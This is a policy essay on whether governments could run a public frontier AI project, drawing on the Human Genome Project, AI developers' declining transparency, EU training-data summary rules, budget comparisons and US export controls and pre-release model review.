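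In October 2026, 11 companies promised the Genesis Mission $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia offered $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and Anthropic and Google also contributed (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). In a funding call worth $293 million, large teams could apply only with a private partner. Small teams did not need one, but companies still outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofits among the first 278 awards.

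Genesis is not trying to build an open model to compete with the companies', so benchmarks cannot show whether it is ahead or behind. The executive order that created it told the department to set policies on who owns the results and how to protect trade secrets, and to control outside partners' access to federal data. The mission could lead to an open release, but unlike the Bermuda Principles, it does not require one.

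The arrangement may be good for science, because researchers get better models than the government could build for the same money. It also creates a dependence like NASA's on SpaceX, but without the leverage of a paying customer. Donated credits usually work only with the donor's products, and an agency that accepts them as a gift is in a weak position to demand the models' training data. Under proposals for a larger international project, governments would build such models themselves.

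### How the laboratories stopped explaining their models

Commercial developers used to disclose much more about their models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the share of its training text that came from each of five sources, although it did not explain what was in two collections of books. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute and dataset construction, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications".

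Meta also came to disclose less about its models. Its paper on the first Llama, in February 2023, listed the training datasets, including one of pirated books. Authors who sued the company that July used the list as evidence. Meta released its next model the same month and described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources. The lawsuit came too late to have caused that change, but it showed every developer that a detailed list could be used against it in court. In 2025 Meta released its flagship model, Llama 4, without a technical report. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 so late that British lawmakers complained the company had broken a public commitment, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

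Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton have tracked the change with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which awards a developer one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses about how it builds a model, how the model works and how people use it. The first edition, in October 2023, covered ten developers (Fortune, 2023). It assessed Hugging Face on a version of BLOOM that BigScience had trained to follow instructions. Hugging Face scored 53, one point behind Meta in first place.

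Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average transparency score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025. Mistral, a French company, lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14.

These figures exaggerate the fall. The 2025 edition added four companies, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. The other nine averaged about 50, compared with 41 for all 13, so the additions account for roughly half of the 17-point drop. The researchers also changed the questions and made some of them harder. Only 30 percent of the companies they approached agreed to prepare a report, down from 74 percent, so the scores may miss information that companies did not submit. However, the refusals are themselves a sign of the retreat, and a drop of 37 points is hard to attribute to the method.

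The retreat was also selective. Companies still tend to publish tests of their models' abilities and risks, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), though outsiders often cannot reproduce them. Companies disclose least about training data and computing, where details could help a competitor or a plaintiff. Publishing a risk assessment gives away less and reassures customers and governments.

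Releasing weights did not guarantee openness about data. The five companies in the index that release weights scored higher on average than the eight that do not, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were all in the bottom half.

### A law that asks for a summary

The EU's AI Act restored a little of the disclosure that companies had abandoned. Article 53 requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, partly so that copyright holders can enforce their rights, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. The duty began in August 2025, but the EU could not enforce it until August 2, 2026.

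Without enforcement, most companies ignored the requirement to publish a summary. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025) reports that OpenAI, Google and Mistral released major models in the second half of 2025 without a meaningful one. By March 2026 only four developers had published a summary, all of them small or open-source, according to the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). Five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin had found 39 summaries. By early December it had found 80, along with 46 other models that appeared to need one.

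The law changed behaviour quickly, but the resulting public summaries are poor. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that companies hid the documents in obscure places and used phrases such as "may use". None of the developers had named any of the main websites they crawled, though the official template asks for them. The lab's grades in *GPAI Training Transparency* show the difference between public projects and the largest firms.

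| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Luciole Base | OpenLLM France | A | A+ |
| PLLuM-12B | Polish government | B+ | C+ |
| Nemotron 3 | Nvidia | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | Meta | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |

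Public funding does not guarantee a good summary. In August the AI Accountability Lab gave Apertus 1.5 only a C for transparency, because the team had declared that it used crawlers but left out the details (*Apertus v1.5*, 2026). The grade had risen to B+ by December. Models trained on public datasets are also easier to document than those trained on licensed or private data, so the grades partly reflect each developer's choice of data.

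Some companies have adopted the public projects' norms without waiting for enforcement. Pleias, a French start-up that trains on openly licensed text, has the best grades, and Hugging Face and Germany's Aleph Alpha are near the top. IBM scored 95 in the transparency index, the highest of any company. The four companies in the index that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest for explaining how they built their models. A bank or hospital may be liable for what went into a model it buys and can ask about it before signing, but few people choose a chatbot by its training data.

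The largest developers have made limited commitments on consent. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others signed an EU code of practice in 2025 that requires them to obey robots.txt when they crawl the web. Meta refused to sign. The commitment applies to new crawling, and no signatory has announced plans to delete older copies of pages whose owners have since objected. The Apertus team deleted such copies, which removed 8 percent of its English text.

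## How far the precedents apply to a public frontier AI project

The Apertus team says it is not trying to match the commercial laboratories. Others want governments to fund a public project to build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. They usually cite as precedents the Human Genome Project or CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that more than 20 governments fund together.

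### What the proposals would build

The most detailed plan is *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. It proposes an institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would study how models work, train large ones, and develop applications and specialised hardware. University and company teams would do most of the less sensitive research, under programme directors with wide freedom to hire and spend. The institution's own staff would do the sensitive work in secure buildings.

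The plan would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centres. The European Union, member governments and private partners would pay most of that up front, and the institution could later sell licences and rent out spare computing. The founding members would be European countries, including Britain and Switzerland, plus Canada.

Access would depend on how dangerous a model was. The institution would begin by releasing open weights. If a model was too risky to publish, vetted firms could license its weights in return for funding. For the most dangerous models, the institution would keep the weights and let customers use the model remotely.

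A company that paid for a particular programme could receive part of the intellectual property. The Human Genome Project's leaders made Germany drop a similar privilege for its sequencing data by threatening to exclude the country from the project. Petropoulos and colleagues propose letting members suspend or expel a government that breaks the rules, but that threat would not affect a company that never joined.

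Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, would rather have the companies inside the project. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a growing coalition of companies and countries that would take four overlapping steps:

1. Design and build chips and data centres that are very hard to steal from or tamper with.
2. Share safety research and agree on a plan for making AI more capable without losing control of it.
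3. Pool computing, staff and technical secrets to build systems well beyond human intelligence.
4. Distribute the benefits around the world, largely through weaker versions of those systems.

No company would have to take a big risk at the start. One might commit 1 percent of its computing power, a competitor might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 percent. Companies and countries could also sign commitments that took effect only once enough others had signed. Brundage wants the United States to lead, with countries that matter to the chip industry joining early and China joining later if possible.

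The aim is to end the race. A project far ahead of everybody else could slow down when safety required it, whereas companies at similar levels would fall behind if they did. But Brundage leaves open how participants would sell what they had built together. Celera and the public laboratories could not agree on commercial rights when they tried to merge their data. Commercial rights are likely to be the hardest question for AI companies too, and the company in the lead would have the most to lose by joining.

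Other writers take the genome project as the model. In *An AI for humanity*, Goodson (2023) compares OpenAI to Celera, since both first promised openness and later became more closed, and calls for an international public project that would surpass commercial models. Lilian Coral, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, proposes an open language model for civic institutions and a new Bermuda-style meeting to set rules for releasing models. The public genome laboratories adopted daily data release two years before Celera existed, so they did not adopt it to stop Celera, as Goodson writes. They could defend the rule under pressure partly because they were already following it, whereas a new AI project would have to set its rules with the race well under way.

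Several proposals concern "middle powers", countries with money and scientists but no leading AI laboratory. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), from Oxford, calls for them to form a partnership before they become more dependent on the United States and China. Public AI's *Airbus for AI* is named after the aircraft maker that European countries set up together. *Project Tapestry* describes a May 2026 meeting in Paris where the AI Alliance, an association that IBM and Meta launched, gathered about 30 researchers and partners to plan a shared open model. In December 2026, European countries agreed to set up the European Future AI Lab, the only one of these ideas with substantial government money behind it. The lab is a public-private venture with more than €1 billion in initial funding and should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's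 *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

### The case against trying

In *The Moonshot*, Leicht sets out a plan for a frontier project run by middle powers and invites sceptics to read it as proof that the idea is absurd. Leicht, who has been one of those sceptics, thinks no single middle power could do it. Their capital markets are too shallow for private investors to fund the project, so governments would have to fund it jointly. Public AI, which supports a shared project, acknowledges much the same problem: the economics favour the largest companies at every stage, from data to staff.

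Brundage adds objections to his own plan. The project could become a huge, ineffective bureaucracy, or it could put too much power in a few hands. It could also fail like the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under international control. Brundage replies that AI began in companies instead of armies, and that chip production depends on a few suppliers, which makes a secret competing project harder. These points suggest that an agreement could be enforced once it existed, but they do less to explain why Washington or Beijing would sign one.

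Experts have been wrong about public projects before. In the mid-1980s the Nobel laureate David Baltimore estimated that sequencing the human genome would take 100 years, according to Issues in Science and Technology. That would have been about right if the technology had stood still. Faster machines got the public laboratories to their goal in 15 years, but the machines helped Celera just as much. The public project survived because it also had enough money to buy them.

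### Comparing the budgets

NHGRI, the NIH's genome institute, estimates that the first draft of the human genome cost about $300 million worldwide and that finishing it cost another $150 million. Celera's parent company had put up $300 million or more, so the two sides had similar budgets for much the same job. The comparison is rough because NHGRI's figure leaves out the earlier mapping, which cost at least tens of millions of dollars and probably hundreds of millions.

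The public side also had a larger programme to draw on. The annual figures in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Genome Project Budget* add up to $1.07 billion for 1999 to 2001, the three years Celera had planned for its own project. Most of that money paid for things other than sequencing human DNA. NHGRI gives a total of $2.7 billion for the whole American project, while the department's figures for 1988 to 2003 add up to $3.8 billion. Much of the difference is because NHGRI's total is in 1991 dollars.

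In AI, the companies have far more money. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion in capital spending for 2026, going by the figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). The table converts European budgets at $1.15 to the euro.

| Race | Public money | Private money | Public to private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft human genome | $300 million | $300 million (Celera) | 1 to 1 |
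| All US genome project funding, 1999 to 2001 | $1.07 billion | $300 million (Celera) | 3.6 to 1 |
| "CERN for AI", average year | About $12.5 billion | $740 billion (four firms, 2026) | 1 to 59 |
| European Future AI Lab, if it spent everything in a year | $1.15 billion | $740 billion (four firms, 2026) | 1 to 640 |

The AI ratios exaggerate the gap, because the four companies also build data centres for cloud customers and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. But if only a tenth of their spending went towards frontier models, together they would still outspend the "CERN for AI" about six to one. Meta plans to spend the least of the four, and its total spending would be nearly twelve times that of the "CERN for AI".

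The proposed budget also quickly became outdated. In January 2025, Petropoulos and colleagues mentioned that Microsoft meant to spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year. The company's figure for 2026 is about $170 billion. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* estimated that a public project would need about 200,000 Nvidia GB200 superchips, or 400,000 graphics processors, to compete with the leading companies by 2026. Jupiter, Germany's largest public supercomputer, has 24,000 graphics processors of an older type.

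Petropoulos and colleagues argue that the richest player will not necessarily win, and cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company that came close to the American leaders with much less money. DeepSeek shows that a skilled team can get more out of its computing power, but other companies can learn from its published methods and apply them with more chips. A public project with a fraction of those companies' budgets could reasonably hope to stay one or two years behind them.

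### A goal that keeps moving

Being a year or two behind did not matter much in genomics, because the sequence could be finished. Celera stopped with a draft, while the public laboratories worked for two more years and produced a finished sequence that has been useful ever since. NHGRI's standard for a finished sequence was more than 95 percent of the genome at 99.99 percent accuracy, and the public project went well beyond the accuracy requirement.

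Coral concedes that AI has no such neat end point. A model that matched the best one of 2026 would be an ordinary product by 2028. The project would also have to keep paying for new chips just to maintain its computing capacity, since Petropoulos and colleagues put the average working life of an AI chip at four years. Governments that join CERN commit to financing it for at least seven years before they may withdraw, so an AI project with the same terms would need to replace its chips before that first commitment ran out.

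Falling costs helped latecomers in genomics. NHGRI estimates that the first human genome sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion, and that a second one in 2003 would have cost about $50 million. AI capabilities also get cheaper to reproduce, so a public project could match last year's at a modest price. That would be enough for translating official documents or supporting scientific research, but not for Brundage's purpose, which depends on the public project being the leader.

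Weather forecasting has no fixed endpoint either, and the public side still recovered, so a moving goal does not by itself rule out recovery. But ECMWF could work from its own data and the firms' published designs. Frontier AI laboratories publish little about how they build their models, and no public institution holds a collection of text as dominant as ECMWF's record of past weather.

### Copying a frontier model

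The public laboratories could re-sequence Celera's genes because the DNA was available to everyone and the method was in the scientific literature. A public team trying to match a frontier model can find much of the training text on the public web, but private AI laboratories keep their training methods secret, along with much of the data they use to turn a raw model into a capable assistant.

Brundage notes that new results from one company seem to surprise the others fairly often, which suggests that each knows things its competitors do not. Still, several companies have reached similar levels of capability, partly because employees move between them. This makes frontier AI different from Myriad's variant database, which competitors could not rebuild because it depended on particular patients. A public project with as much money and as many experienced engineers could probably catch up.

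A public frontier AI project would have trouble hiring engineers. Petropoulos and colleagues want its legal form to allow competitive salaries, and recommend a Joint Undertaking, a type of European Union body that runs research with private partners. But they warn that EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that manages Europe's supercomputers, voluntarily adopted restrictive hiring conditions and nationality requirements.

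A public project's own rules could also slow it down. If it respected licences as strictly as the Apertus team, it often couldn't train on the answers of stronger commercial models, a shortcut that less scrupulous competitors could take. The genome project's sharing rule, by contrast, did little to slow it down.

### When sharing is dangerous

The Bermuda Principles were based on the assumption that publishing more sequence data sooner was good for everyone. This was nearly true of the human reference sequence but less true of patients' genetic data, which funders later put behind access controls.

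Model weights raise a harder problem, because anyone who has a copy can modify it and use it for any purpose. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Petropoulos and colleagues therefore abandon open release for the most dangerous models. Brundage expects the project to publish the weights of weaker models and leaves open whether it could ever safely publish the strongest. Brundage would also try dividing technical secrets among the project's own staff so that no single leaker could reveal everything, which is nearly the opposite of nightly deposits in a public database.

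In 2023 Goodson argued for openness, calling talk of extinction from AI a "science fiction smokescreen" created by technology companies and saying the genome project had resolved its important ethical issues "without drama". AI systems have since produced findings that their developers consider unsafe to publish, which weakens this part of Goodson's case whether or not AI poses an extinction risk.

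In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet (Anthropic 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which the US standards agency NIST adopted to protect against quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings, and they are not publishing their methods or saying exactly when they made the discoveries.

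In July, Anthropic had published two other attacks that its researchers found with an AI model. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and the other worked on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The company seems to publish an attack only if nobody depends on what it breaks.

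In December, a rule like Bermuda's, which required publication within a day, would have exposed the weaknesses to attackers before banks, hospitals and governments could replace the affected systems. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves do not expect to finish moving to the new standards until the first half of 2027.

Secrecy also prevents outside cryptographers from checking the findings or working out which systems are most exposed, so they have to take the companies' word that there is no immediate danger. Security researchers normally deal with this by telling the maker of a flawed product in private and publishing after a fixed period. The joint statement gives no publication date, and setting one may be impossible because the flaw is in the mathematics and nobody can repair it for everyone at once. A company could also give safety as its reason for secrecy when the real reason is commercial.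 OpenAI cited both safety and commercial reasons in 2023 when it withheld details of GPT-4.

The government wanted more secrecy than the companies did. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked the two companies to pause this research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Google had also told the government about unexpectedly fast progress, and that some officials feared China would steal the work. Whether all the companies paused is unclear. Their statement does not mention a pause, and it endorses cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things.

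A public AI project would face the same decisions, and public ownership would not make them easier, but the project might do better at settling in advance who makes them. Petropoulos and colleagues propose that the institution tighten its own oversight when its models cross predefined thresholds. Brundage wants openness about conduct even if the weights stay secret. The public would know who can change a model's behaviour, the project would investigate security failures thoroughly, and staff could safely contradict a false claim by their leaders. These rules are more useful for a dangerous technology than a promise to publish everything, but they are harder to enforce. Anyone could check whether a sequence was in GenBank, while only insiders would know whether managers had hidden an incident.

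### What governments can demand from the laboratories

Governments can influence the companies that build frontier models without building one themselves. NASA could set safety requirements for Crew Dragon because it was paying for the flights. The American government can use purchases, computing, export controls and early access to models in a similar way, though with very different results.

Purchasing is the closest to NASA's method, because an agency that buys an AI service can require documents, tests or changes before it pays. But SpaceX relied heavily on NASA's money, while AI companies sell mainly to businesses and the public and would lose little revenue if an agency refused to buy. The government has weakened its position further by accepting donated tools and credits for the Genesis Mission.

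Governments have little computing to offer AI companies, which own far more of it, but they control land, power supplies and permits. Brundage suggests that several companies could share sites where the government provided electricity and physical security, with separate chips for each company. Governments could also push chip makers to add better protection against theft, which individual AI developers have too little bargaining power to demand. A company that accepted such help would have a reason to accept conditions, as SpaceX did, but this is still only a proposal.

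In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Brennan Center (2026) describes the result as a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models on June 12 and restored them on July 1. Such controls work on a model that runs on its developer's machines. Once the weights are public, the government can at most restrict other things, such as the chips that run them, so its strongest legal tool has the least effect on the most open developers.

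Early government access to models is the newest instrument. Since 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI have let a government testing centre, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examine models before release, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong.

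On paper this is about as weak as the FAA's recommended practices for private spacecraft. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. Just Security, a law website, argues that the order could not have created one, because it relied on no existing statute and Congress had passed no new law.

In practice, companies have found it hard to refuse the administration. Two weeks after Anthropic lost its models, the administration pressed OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of approved customers. OpenAI agreed but said it did not believe this process "should become the long-term default" (quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Conner's Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), calls the result a de facto licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from a different political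 direction, which makes it more convincing. VandeHei reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models.

A company can decline the review, but it knows that the Commerce Department has stopped a release before. The export controls supply the force that the voluntary framework lacks. Compared with NASA's contracts, though, the system is missing some important parts:

| Instrument | Can the company refuse? | Are the requirements public? | What can the government stop? |
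|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's crew contracts | Only by giving up the contract | Yes | Flights by its own astronauts |
| Contracts for AI services | Only by giving up the sale | Usually | Its own use of the model |
| Export controls on models | No | The general rules are | Foreign access, and in June 2026 the whole release |
| Review before release | On paper | No | Nothing without another legal power |
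| FAA's recommended practices | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

NASA published its requirements for crew vehicles, so SpaceX and Boeing knew what they would have to prove. By contrast, the administration finished its framework for AI models in early August 2026 and kept it secret, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. *De Facto Licensing System* also lists basic questions that remain open, including which models the framework covers and who may read it. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approvals an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" in remarks quoted by PYMNTS.

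Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed list of tests for dangerous abilities could help people misuse a model. But a company cannot design for a standard it has not seen, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government stopped a model because it was dangerous or because its maker was out of favour. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a series of company-by-company interventions without clear rules. NASA's record shows why publication matters, since the public learned how badly NASA had judged Starliner only when it released the investigation.

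VandeHei thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models thoroughly. The government often lacked that capacity with Boeing, whose simulator data NASA never fully analysed. Relying on the NSA also puts the work in an agency that is used to secrecy and has an interest in some weaknesses remaining unfixed, because it breaks codes. In December, however, the agency publicly urged everyone to replace the vulnerable systems.

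Governments outside the United States have less leverage. They can regulate what companies sell in their markets, as the European Union does. Some also control parts of the chip supply chain. Brundage notes that the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of one essential machine. But none of them could have kept Fable 5 available in June. Conner also asks whether the American framework even allows companies to share unreleased models with other governments.

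Having a fallback is probably the best argument for a public AI project that has no realistic chance of leading. NASA could refuse to bring its astronauts home on Starliner because it had another way to get them back. A government with its own public model could refuse a company's terms, or survive losing access, for any task the public model did well enough. In Ticino, a public model already translates documents well enough. A public model probably could not defend a country's networks well enough against the newest models, and a project on the scale of the European Future AI Lab is unlikely to change that.
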